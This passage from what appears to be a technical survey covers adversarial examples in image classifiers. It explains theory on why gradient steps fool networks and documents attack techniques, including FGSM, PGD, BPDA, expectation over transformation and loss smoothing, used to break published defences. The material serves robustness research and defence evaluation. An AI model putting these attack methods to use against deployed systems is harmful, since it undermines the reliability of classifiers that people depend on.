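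Enlarging an image by turning each pixel into a block of $k^2$ copies adds no information, so a network for the enlarged images could be as robust as one for the originals. A linear classifier can divide each original weight $v$ equally among the copies, giving each one $v/k^2$, which leaves the scores and the $\ell_1$ norm unchanged. But random initial weights shrink only by a factor of $k$, so their $\ell_1$ norm becomes $k$ times larger.

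Ordinary training may never correct this. In a fully connected first layer, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the value of its pixel. Copies of a pixel in an enlarged image have equal values, so their weights change by equal amounts, and any random differences between those weights remain. The differences have no effect on ordinary enlarged images, but an attacker can exploit them by changing the copies separately. This can only partly explain the results for the convolutional networks in the experiment, which share weights across the image.

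A designer can build in some of the averaging with pooling layers, which replace each block of values with its mean. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that networks with these layers were more robust than similar networks without them and had about the same accuracy. They were still more vulnerable than the theory predicted, because their gradients grew about tenfold during training.

As training continued, the gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, where they grew with $\sqrt{d}$. A defender who measures gradients only on training data would therefore underestimate how easily an attacker can change the label of a new image.

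### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016) rejected the argument from dimension in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They pointed out that the original score $w \cdot x$ is also a sum of $d$ terms. If the score grows as fast as the shift, a larger image is no easier to attack.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which gives 51 times as many pixels. A linear support vector machine, a classifier that tries to leave a wide gap between the two classes, had a 2.7% error rate at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the test digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel (root mean square) at either size.

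They also constructed a problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black or all white, depending on the class. The trained linear classifier ignored the noise and gave equal weight to all 5,000 pixels on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey to reach the boundary, which means changing each pixel by 0.5, sixteen times the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10. By then the image really is halfway between the classes. So a linear classifier can be very robust even with 10,000 inputs.

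These results are compatible with those of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, because the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that brings a linear classifier to its boundary is

$$\epsilon_{\min} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1},$$

where $b$ is a constant added to the score. If the weights are random relative to the image, the terms of $w \cdot x$ partly cancel, and the numerator grows more slowly than the denominator. If the weights follow a pattern in the image, the terms reinforce each other and the two can grow together. The support vector machine penalised long weight vectors, which favours spreading weight evenly over neighbouring pixels. The deep networks started from random weights and had no such penalty on their gradients unless the researchers added one.

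Tanay and Griffin give their own explanation of why the boundary can lie close to the data. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can tilt its boundary towards a direction in which the data hardly vary without making many more mistakes, but the tilted boundary passes much closer to every image. In one of their examples, the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data but brings the average image of each class about six times closer to the boundary.

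On the MNIST digits, the tilt depended on how strongly the support vector machine penalised long weight vectors. The tilt is the angle between this classifier and the one that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average. It was about 4° with the strongest penalty and about 83° with a weak one. The weakly penalised classifiers also made more errors on new digits, so the tilt came partly from overfitting, which means fitting accidental details of the training data.

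Tanay and Griffin suggested that the adversarial examples of deep networks have the same cause, but the evidence for this is weaker. Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout, a common method against overfitting, did not significantly reduce vulnerability. Tanay and Griffin could answer that a penalty must act on distances between pixels to prevent tilting, and they showed that the penalty stopped working even for a linear classifier after standard rescaling of the inputs. But they did not know whether a suitable penalty exists for deep networks, or how to impose one.

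Tilting also can't explain every adversarial example, because it covers only those that leave the surface on which natural images lie. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Stutz and colleagues that adversarial examples exist on that surface too.

Still, a network can be perfectly accurate on natural images and have adversarial examples close to them. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) gives a simple case in which all the data lie on one line through a high-dimensional space. A tilted linear classifier labels every point on the line correctly, yet each point has an adversarial example just off the line.

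The most recent large test suggests that image size plays a role but doesn't establish why. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, trained 192 networks on three sets of images at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. Some networks were undefended, some were adversarially trained, and some cleaned or compressed their inputs. In general, the larger the images, the smaller the change per pixel that fooled 90% of them.

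The strength of the effect varied. On photographs of vegetable seeds, going from 64 to 400 pixels per side reduced the mean squared change needed to cause a wrong answer by a factor of about 30 for one adversarially trained network, but only about 4 for the same architecture with JPEG compression of its inputs. The factor would be 39 if the distance to the boundary and the Euclidean length of the gradient both stayed constant. Shrinking a photograph also removes detail, so the task differed slightly between image sizes.

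Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also examined theorems that derive the existence of adversarial examples from the geometry of high-dimensional space alone. The theorems assume that the images of each class spread widely through the space of possible images. But in their data, the fraction of the space that each class occupied shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. With the measured values, one well-known lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example fell below zero, which made it uninformative. The researchers leave open whether the effect of image size comes mainly from the data or from the design of the networks.

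### How far the slope can be trusted

A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the score of a two-class network. Petersen and Zech prove that if the region around an image extends more than

$$\frac{|\Phi(x)|}{\|\nabla \Phi(x)\|}$$

in every direction, and the true label stays the same over that distance too, a step along the gradient produces an adversarial example. If the region is smaller, the theorem gives no guarantee, although the step may still work.

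If the loss is $L$-smooth, the effect of curvature is easy to bound. An FGSM step has a squared Euclidean length of $\epsilon^2 d$, so the loss rises by at least

$$\epsilon \|\nabla_x J\|_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} L \epsilon^2 d.$$

Doubling $\epsilon$ doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so the linear prediction is most reliable when $\epsilon$ is small. A single step can fail if the slope changes too much along the way. Curvature can also help the attacker. In the networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 pixels a side, the gradients at the original images were on average half as large as those nearby, so the slope at the starting point underestimated the damage.

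The same researchers found an almost one-to-one relationship between a network's average gradient norm and the share of images whose classification an attacker could change, whichever training method they used. This is good evidence that the size of the gradient matters. However, their attack budgets were only 0.5% of the pixel range in one set of experiments and 0.08% in the other, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget is about 3%, so the results don't show that the loss is close to linear over changes that large.

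*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that, to fool a linear classifier, random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest adversarial change, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat. They also considered an attacker limited to the best combination of $m$ randomly chosen directions, who should need a change $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as an attacker who can use every direction.

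The prediction was tested on two small networks, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger ones for ImageNet, a collection of photographs. When the attacker could use only between a hundredth and a quarter of the directions, the average change needed was within 10% of the prediction in every case. Curved boundaries would generally have caused a larger mismatch, so the boundaries of these undefended networks were probably close to flat near the images. An attacker confined to a random 1% of the directions needed a change only about ten or eleven times as large as one who could use them all, and a change of that size can still be hard to see on a photograph.

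## Is a single gradient step provably enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation predicts that one gradient step will often fool a network. Since 2020, mathematicians have proved this for several kinds of network, mostly ones with random weights. Earlier theorems had shown only that adversarial examples exist.

### Existence without a search

The earlier theorems rely on isoperimetry, the study of how fast a region grows when you add every point within a given distance of it. In high dimensions, this growth is very fast. For example, a classifier might give one label to half of a sphere of radius $\sqrt{3072}$ (about 55) in the space of CIFAR-sized inputs, and another label to the rest. However it divides the sphere, at least 99.7% of the points lie within a distance of 3 of a point with the other label.

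Gilmer et al. and Shafahi et al. developed versions of this argument in 2018. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, point out that it explains why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why FGSM finds them so easily. An attacker who knows that a misclassified point lies within a distance of 3 of the input still has to search 3,072 dimensions to find it.

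Daniely and Schacham (2020) also object, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, that these theorems depend on how the inputs are distributed and apply to every classifier, so they can't explain adversarial examples in tasks where a robust classifier exists. Image recognition seems to be one of these tasks, since people recognise images without being fooled by such small changes.

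Isoperimetry can also apply to random weights instead of random inputs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses the fact that rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights in the opposite direction. If the weights are random and every rotation of them is equally likely, any fixed input behaves like a random one. The proof shows that adversarial examples exist for random convolutional networks, but not how to find them. It rotates only the values at each position of the input, and the distance within which an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist shrinks as the number of those values grows. A colour image has three per pixel, too few for a useful guarantee.

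### One step on a random two-layer network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with $d$ inputs, $k$ hidden units and one output:

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\, \psi(w_1 \cdot x) + \dots + a_k\, \psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The sign of $f(x)$ is the predicted label, and $\psi$ is the activation function, such as a ReLU. Each weight vector $w_\ell$ has independent normal entries with variance $1/d$, so its length is about 1. Each $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input $x$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. A random network has no true labels, so an adversarial example here is a change much shorter than $x$ that flips the sign of $f(x)$.

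The proof depends on the sizes of the output, the gradient and the curvature.

The network's output is of order 1. Each $w_\ell \cdot x$ follows a standard normal distribution, so the terms of the sum are about 1 in size. Because their signs are random, the sum of $k$ terms is roughly $\sqrt{k}$ in size, and the factor $1/\sqrt{k}$ cancels this. For a ReLU network, the typical output is about 0.71 in size.

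The gradient is also of order 1 in length. It equals

$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{a_1\, \psi'(w_1 \cdot x)\, w_1 + \dots + a_k\, \psi'(w_k \cdot x)\, w_k}{\sqrt{k}},$$

which is another sum of $k$ terms with random signs, though the terms are now vectors. For a ReLU network, its length is about 0.71 too.

If the slope stayed constant, the sign of $f$ would flip at a distance of $|f(x)| / \|\nabla f(x)\|$ from $x$. For a wide ReLU network, this ratio behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so it is below 2 about 95% of the time. A CIFAR-sized input has length 55, so a change of length 2 is less than 4% of that length.

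The curvature determines whether the slope does stay constant. For a smooth activation function, the second derivative in a direction $u$ of length 1 is

$$\frac{a_1\, \psi''(w_1 \cdot x)\, (w_1 \cdot u)^2 + \dots + a_k\, \psi''(w_k \cdot x)\, (w_k \cdot u)^2}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

A random weight vector has only a small component along $u$, so $(w_\ell \cdot u)^2$ is about $1/d$, and so is the whole sum. Even in the most curved direction, the second derivative is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. Moving a distance $r$ therefore changes the gradient by at most about $r/\sqrt{d}$. With $r = 2$ and $d = 3072$, that is about 0.04, while the gradient itself is of order 1.

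The function is thus nearly linear within any distance much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$, a range that Bubeck and colleagues call the mesoscopic scale. It may be very complicated farther out, but the attacker doesn't need to go that far.

A short lemma turns this into an attack. If the attacker adds $\eta \nabla f(x) / \|\nabla f(x)\|^2$ to the input, the output changes by $\eta$, with an error of at most $|\eta|$ times the largest relative change in the gradient within one step length of the input. Suppose the output is 0.7 and the gradient changes by at most 10% within that distance. A step with $\eta = -1$ then brings the output to between −0.4 and −0.2, which flips the label.

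ReLU networks need a different argument, because their gradient jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues show that few units switch during a short move. With $d = 3072$, moving a distance of 1 in a fixed direction switches about 0.6% of the units and changes the gradient by about a tenth of its length.

The theorems hold with probability at least $1 - \gamma$, and the step has length at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$. Cutting the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% raises this bound by only about 41%. For smooth activations, the width $k$ can be constant or grow with $d$, as long as it grows more slowly than exponentially. For ReLUs, $k$ must be at least about $d \log^2 d$ and well below $\exp(d^{0.24})$.

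These conditions apply to very large dimensions. The ReLU theorem requires $k \geq C_1 d \log^2 d$ and $d/\log d \geq C_2 \log^4(k) \log(1/\gamma)$. If both constants were 1, a network for CIFAR-sized inputs would need at least 198,000 hidden units to meet the first condition but no more than about 80 to meet the second.

For networks of ordinary size, the experiments are better evidence. Bubeck and colleagues tried 100 random networks of each size on 100 random inputs each. With one hidden layer, a single step always flipped the sign when $d$ and $k$ were both larger than 50. The required step size stayed roughly constant as either grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, although the deeper ones had to be larger before every attack succeeded.

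For ReLU networks, the attacker can use the fixed direction $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$ instead of the gradient at the input. It works for any given input with high probability, once the attacker chooses whether to add or subtract it. A ReLU has slope 0 or 1, and about half the units are on for any input, so the gradient contains about half the terms of this sum. The gradient and the fixed direction are therefore about 45° apart, and a step along the fixed direction has to be only about 1.4 times as long as a gradient step.

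### Narrower, wider, deeper and convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham had proved the first theorem of this kind a year earlier, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their attack is gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. They showed that the gradient's length stays above a fixed value throughout a ball around the input, so an attacker who keeps following the gradient must eventually push the output past zero. The gradient can still change direction along the way, so the proof needs many small steps. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the layers don't have to get narrower. Bubeck and colleagues confirmed this for most widths of two-layer networks and reduced the attack to one step.

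*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. The layers' widths can differ greatly, as long as each is at most polynomial in the others. The proof has to control the gradient at every point of a ball around the input, and how hard this is depends on how many dimensions the ball still has after passing through the layers. A narrow layer reduces that number for all later layers, so the proof divides the network at its bottlenecks.

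The bound on the step length grows exponentially with the number of layers. Some limit on depth is unavoidable, because when the depth grows as a large enough power of $d$, a random ReLU network can be nearly constant. Such a network has no adversarial examples simply because it gives almost every input the same label.

Bubeck and colleagues left open what happens when the width $k$ is exponential in the input dimension $d$, and Bartlett and colleagues did not cover very wide networks either. In 2022 Montanari and Wu proved that the attack works on fully connected random networks of any width, including in the limit of infinite width.

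Earlier proofs showed that the function is nearly linear in every direction around the input, which gets harder to guarantee as the number of units grows. Montanari and Wu needed it to be nearly linear only along the gradient. This was difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function. They fixed only the information about the weights contained in the gradient and treated the rest as freshly random.

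The theorem also allows almost any activation function that isn't constant, but the scale of the input matters. If the units respond only to values above 1 and the input is much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$, all the units are probably off, and a small change to the input has no effect on the output.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved the newest result for convolutional networks in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*: one gradient step, about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length, flips the label with probability at least 95%. Here $d$ is now the total number of input values. No attack can do much better in general, since even a random linear classifier typically needs a change of that order.

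The theorem assumes a fixed depth and a smooth activation function. The number of channels (values stored at each position) must not grow much from one layer to the next. This excludes many practical image networks, whose first layer turns three colour channels into dozens. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result also holds for ReLUs. A theorem shows that adversarial examples exist for random convolutional ReLU networks, but no one has yet proved that a gradient step finds them.

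### Networks whose weights barely move in training

A trained network could behave quite differently from the random network it started as. The easiest case to analyse is lazy training, in which a network is so wide that it can fit the data while each unit's weights hardly move. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) define the lazy regime for a two-layer ReLU network of width $m$ as one where every unit's weight vector stays within $C_0/\sqrt{m}$ of its random starting point, for some constant $C_0$.

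When the weights stay close enough to their starting values, one gradient step provably flips the label with a change of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length. The starting weights already give a small output and a large gradient, and such small movements can't alter either much. The theorem covers every network within the allowed distance at once, however it was trained, so even adversarial training can't help while the weights stay that close. For inputs of fixed length, at least 90% have an adversarial example within a budget of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors.

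The width must lie between $d^{2.4}$ and a constant times $\exp(d^{0.24})$. For MNIST digits, where $d = 784$ pixels, the lower limit is nearly 9 million units. Wang and colleagues tested much narrower networks, with 1,000 to 100,000 units, trained to tell 0s from 1s in images resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. The networks misclassified less than 1% of the test digits, and the change needed to fool them still shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, as the theorem predicts.

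The same experiments also showed that, at least on this very easy task, the result stops applying after the weights move only a small distance. In adversarially trained networks with 1,000 units, robust accuracy fell to zero once the budget slightly exceeded $5/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length, or 18% for full-size digits. Wang and colleagues then fixed the budget at 20% and let the weights move farther. Once each weight vector could move slightly more than $25/\sqrt{m}$, adversarial training produced networks that resisted PGD completely. At a width of 1,000, that distance is 0.79, or about 3% of each weight vector's starting length of about 28.

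*Lazy training* is also called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) reports that few analyses cover ordinarily trained networks, even in this regime. It cites a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that adversarial training in this regime reduces robustness if it continues too long.

### Networks that training has reshaped

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves a result that doesn't require the weights to stay near their starting point. It covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained by gradient flow until they classify every training example correctly and the loss approaches zero. The direction of the weights then converges to one that satisfies the first-order conditions for making the weights as small as possible while giving every training example a score of at least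 1 on the correct side. Minimizing the weights in this way can conflict with robustness.

The conflict is visible in an example with $d$ training inputs, each of length $\sqrt{d}$ and at right angles to all the others. Half have a positive label and half a negative one. Both of the following networks have one hidden unit per example and give every example a score of exactly 1 or −1:

- In the robust network, unit $j$ has weights $2x_j/d$ and a bias of −1. On any example, every unit but one is well below its threshold, and flipping the label takes a change of at least $\sqrt{d}/2$.
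- In the fragile network, the weights are half as large, $x_j/d$, and the biases are zero. On any example, every unit but one is exactly at its threshold, so a small change can switch on many units at once. A change of length $2\sqrt{2}$ pushes a score of 1 down to −1.

With $d = 3072$, the robust network withstands changes of up to 27.7, while a change of 2.8 is enough to fool the fragile one. Yet the fragile network has smaller weights, and gradient flow tends toward solutions with small weights.

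The general theorem shows that one fixed change, proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, fools the trained network on every training example. Here $x_i$ is a training input and $y_i$ is its label, +1 or −1. The attacker subtracts the change from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. If the labels are roughly balanced, the length of the change is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d/m}$ for $m$ training examples. An attacker who has the training data can compute the change without the network's weights.

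This result doesn't guarantee that a gradient step will succeed, however, as the fragile network shows. At a training example, most of its units are exactly at their thresholds, where common software sets the slope of a ReLU to zero. The computed gradient then involves only the one active unit, and following it can bring the score down to zero but never below. If the attacker first shifts the input very slightly at random, about half of the other units switch on, and a single gradient step of length about 3 flips the label.

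The theorem also covers only the training examples, not new inputs, and those examples must be few and nearly at right angles to one another. For random inputs, there can be at most $\sqrt{d}$ of them, up to logarithmic factors, or a few dozen for CIFAR-sized inputs. Vardi and colleagues extend the theorem to larger datasets in which only a few examples have the minimum score.

The experiments also covered larger datasets, with up to $d^{1.5}$ random points and random labels. At least 92% of the points had scores within 10% of the minimum, and one small change flipped the labels of all those points. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. With random labels, the network can only memorize individual examples, so these experiments are weak evidence about photographs.

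No theorem described here covers a deep network trained on photographs in the ordinary way. The experiments suggest that such networks often have the same weakness. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, and gradient descent fooled them on most examples by moving inputs of length 28 a few units.

One step is not always enough in practice either. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a network somewhat robust to one-step attacks, and Madry and colleagues showed in 2018 that attacks with several steps still fool such networks. Bubeck and colleagues wrote in 2021 that explaining this theoretically remained a challenge.

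## When does the gradient mislead, and does hiding it protect a model?

A gradient describes the loss at a single point, but an attacker needs to know what happens up to $\epsilon$ away. On a straight path from $x$ to $x + \eta$, the loss changes by the average slope along the way:

$$J(x + \eta) - J(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla J(x + t\eta) \cdot \eta \; dt.$$

FGSM estimates that average from the slope at the start, $t = 0$. An attack therefore needs a loss that is not only differentiable but smooth enough that its gradient keeps pointing in roughly the same direction over a distance of $\epsilon$.

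Let $s = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives. To second order, an FGSM step raises the loss by

$$\epsilon \|\nabla_x J\|_1 + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\, s^\top H s.$$

The second term measures the error in the linear prediction. If it is negative and as large as the first, the step achieves nothing.

Tiny ripples in the loss surface can make the gradient misleading. Suppose the loss rises steadily by 10 per unit along some direction, so that a move of 8/255 adds 0.31. Suppose also that a sine-wave ripple raises or lowers the loss by at most 0.01 and repeats every 1/255. The ripple hardly affects the loss, but its slope varies between −16 and 16, so the total slope ranges from −6 to 26. At more than a quarter of starting points, the gradient points the wrong way. The second-order term for the same move can be as large as 12.6, about 40 times the real increase.

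PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step, so each gradient only has to point toward higher loss over the length of that step. But PGD can still get stuck at a small local maximum of the loss.

### Training that curves the loss

Training on FGSM examples can create this kind of curvature. It lowers the loss at the points FGSM reaches, either by making the network robust throughout the budget or by making the loss curve so sharply near each image that FGSM goes in a useless direction. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, called the second outcome a degenerate minimum and found it in Inception v3, a large ImageNet network that Kurakin and others had earlier trained on single-step examples.

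They attacked this network and an ordinary Inception v3 with a budget of 16/256. Their single-step attack was a variant of FGSM that moves the image towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified.

| Attack | Gradients used | Ordinary network | Trained on single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.0% | 22.0% |
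| One step | 1 | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random half-step, then one step | 1 | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two steps | 2 | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The random half-step moves every number in the image up or down by $\epsilon/2$, which takes the image out of the sharply curved area before the attacker computes the gradient. On the specially trained network, this random step followed by a gradient step worked better than two gradient steps from the original image, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient.

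The loss near the images was steeper in the specially trained network than in the ordinary one, with an average gradient length of 0.17 compared with 0.10, but the gradient pointed the wrong way. The cosine similarity between the changes made by one-step and multi-step attacks fell from 0.13 to 0.02, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) followed the same process on CIFAR-10. Early in training, FGSM raised the loss about as much as PGD did. Later a large gap opened between them, and the loss surface became sharply curved near the images.

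Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that FGSM training helped against multi-step attacks when the budget was small, as one would expect where the loss is nearly linear, but not when the budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Adding a random start to the training attack doesn't always fix this. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way, and it correctly classified over 90% of examples from the training attack but only 18.0% of those from a 20-step PGD attack.

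### A hundred thousand random starts

If one step can miss an adversarial example, PGD might miss one too. In principle, the loss within the budget could have a huge number of local maxima, most of them too low to be useful, so an attacker would need luck to reach a high one.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on a handful of images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. For each image, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising.

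The PGD runs ended at many different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, with angles between them close to 90°. Yet for a given image and network, the losses at these maxima were nearly the same, with no outliers. The losses were much lower for adversarially trained networks, but just as tightly clustered. An attacker can therefore expect to do almost as well with one run of PGD as with thousands, at least on networks like these.

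Some of the adversarial changes even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. Under a linear approximation, such a change would lower the loss, so that gradient points to only some of the adversarial examples nearby.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much better maxima than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD would also resist all other such "first-order" attacks. They found some support for this in a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD. It kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 46.8% under 30 steps with a different loss function.

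The experiment can't rule out a higher maximum that few starting points lead to, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. In high dimensions, a region can be wide in every direction and still contain almost none of the starting points. Imagine a box that covers 99% of the allowed range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. It contains only about 4 in $10^{14}$ of the whole region's volume, so 100,000 random starts would almost certainly miss it. (PGD could still enter the box from outside, and the tight clustering of the results is some evidence against large surprises.)

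Mądry and colleagues compare their first-order attacker with the attacker in modern cryptography, who can use any method that takes only a polynomial amount of computation. Their attacker, however, is limited to attacks based on gradients of the loss, so a defence that ruins the gradient can stop all of these attacks without removing any adversarial examples.

### Broken, random and vanishing gradients

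*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes three ways a defence's design can mask gradients. The gradients can be missing or incorrect, random, or too large or small to be useful. Attackers have a general method for getting around each type of masking.

**Shattered gradients** come from steps with no useful derivative, such as rounding the pixels, where the derivative is zero almost everywhere. But over a wider range, a rounded value rises about as fast as the original. The attacker can therefore run the rounding step $g$ as usual on the forward pass and treat it as $g(x) = x$ on the backward pass. This technique, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), also works with other smooth approximations of $g$.

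The stand-in has to resemble the step it replaces. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression leave a clean image nearly unchanged, which makes $g(x) = x$ a good approximation. That approximation is poor for defences that redraw the image with a generative model.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random changes to the image or the network. One gradient reflects one random draw, and the next draw may point elsewhere. The attacker instead raises the average loss over the randomness $r$, using

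$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[J(x, r)] \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x, r_i).$$

This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The noise in the estimate shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many passes.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** often come from defences that apply a network many times in a row, because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds together. A defender can also saturate the softmax by multiplying all the scores by 1,000. The labels stay the same, but the probability of the chosen label usually rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero. The attacker can avoid this by working with the scores directly, for example by increasing the best wrong score relative to the correct one.

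A deterministic defence can also make the loss jump at many places, with no single step for the attacker to replace. The attacker can then average the loss over random points near the image, which smooths out ripples like the one described earlier. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) stresses that this serves a different purpose from EOT, which averages over the model's randomness.

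Gradient masking can also arise by accident. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in a fully differentiable network after researchers added a convolutional front end with a skip connection. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites a 2025 finding by Li and others that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings.

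*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) advises three checks that can detect misleading gradients. Multi-step attacks should beat single-step ones, white-box attacks should beat attacks with less information, and an attack with no limit on the change should always succeed. The network trained on single steps fails the second check, because it misclassified 36.3% of examples made for a different network but only 26.6% of single-step examples made with its own gradients.

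### Thirteen defences

Seven of the defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, relied on obfuscated gradients, according to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Carlini, one of its authors, later wrote that over half of the defences published there were significantly less robust than claimed.

Researchers then began to test their defences with attacks designed for those defences, but the results were still unreliable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from leading conferences, using only existing techniques. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10, where the budget was about 8/255, except for the ensemble trained for diversity, where it was 0.01.

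| Defence | Earlier robust accuracy | New robust accuracy | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 0.16% | Smoothed the loss over nearby inputs |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% | Removed numerically fragile steps, tried several target labels |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | Took larger and more steps, repeated them, added a second attack |
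| Adversarially trained detectors | 30% | 11% | Fooled only the detector for the predicted label |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 43.9% | Averaged over the defence's randomness |

The k-winners-take-all defence deliberately makes the loss jump. In each layer, it sets all but the $k$ largest outputs to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many units on or off. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked it with 100 PGD steps, estimating a smoothed gradient at each step from 20,000 small changes to the input. This took at least 2 million forward passes per image. The defended network had also been adversarially trained, and it was less robust than it would have been without the k-winners-take-all activation.

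Mixup inference, which blends the input with other random images, added very little protection. The network using it kept much of its accuracy, but that network had also received adversarial training, and a similar network without the blending scored 42.5%.

In the test of the error-correcting codes, accuracy was reported as nearly 40% even when each pixel could move by 0.5, half the full range. This was a clear sign that the test's attack was too weak. Changes that large can turn every image into the same grey square, which leaves any classifier guessing among ten labels, with about 10% accuracy.

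### Multi-resolution ensembles

Defences have continued to fail in similar ways. In 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere* reported high robustness on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, classifies them from several layers of one network and combines the results with CrossMax. This function adjusts the scores so that no layer or label can dominate, then takes the third-highest value for each label.

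Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, left it with 61.8% robust accuracy. They then lowered that figure in stages:

- Ordinary PGD with 500 steps reduced it to 54.0%.
- Replacing CrossMax with a simple average, attacking that version and testing the results on the real defence reduced it to 32.6%.
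- Averaging over the randomness reduced it to 27.5%.
- More steps, more averaging and a different loss reduced it to 11.3%.

The figure was 10.9% when an image counted as broken if either this attack or a second one succeeded. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. The attacks used only 100 test images, but the drops are far too large to be due to chance.

Plots of the loss showed why the original attack had failed. The surface was full of spikes, most of which disappeared when the researchers held the random choices fixed. They also retrained the last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one in only 60% of cases. Its failures on the real defence were therefore weak evidence that the defence was robust.

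The defence had seemed convincing partly because large changes made by following its gradients looked like the target class, such as a cat. Adversarially trained networks often have this property, but this much weaker defence had it too.

The first version of the attackers' report also had a mistake, a bug that allowed changes up to ten times the budget. One of the defence's creators found it. An attack is easier to check than a defence because anyone can measure the changed images. Zhang and colleagues now do this with a separate program.

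### Diffusion purification

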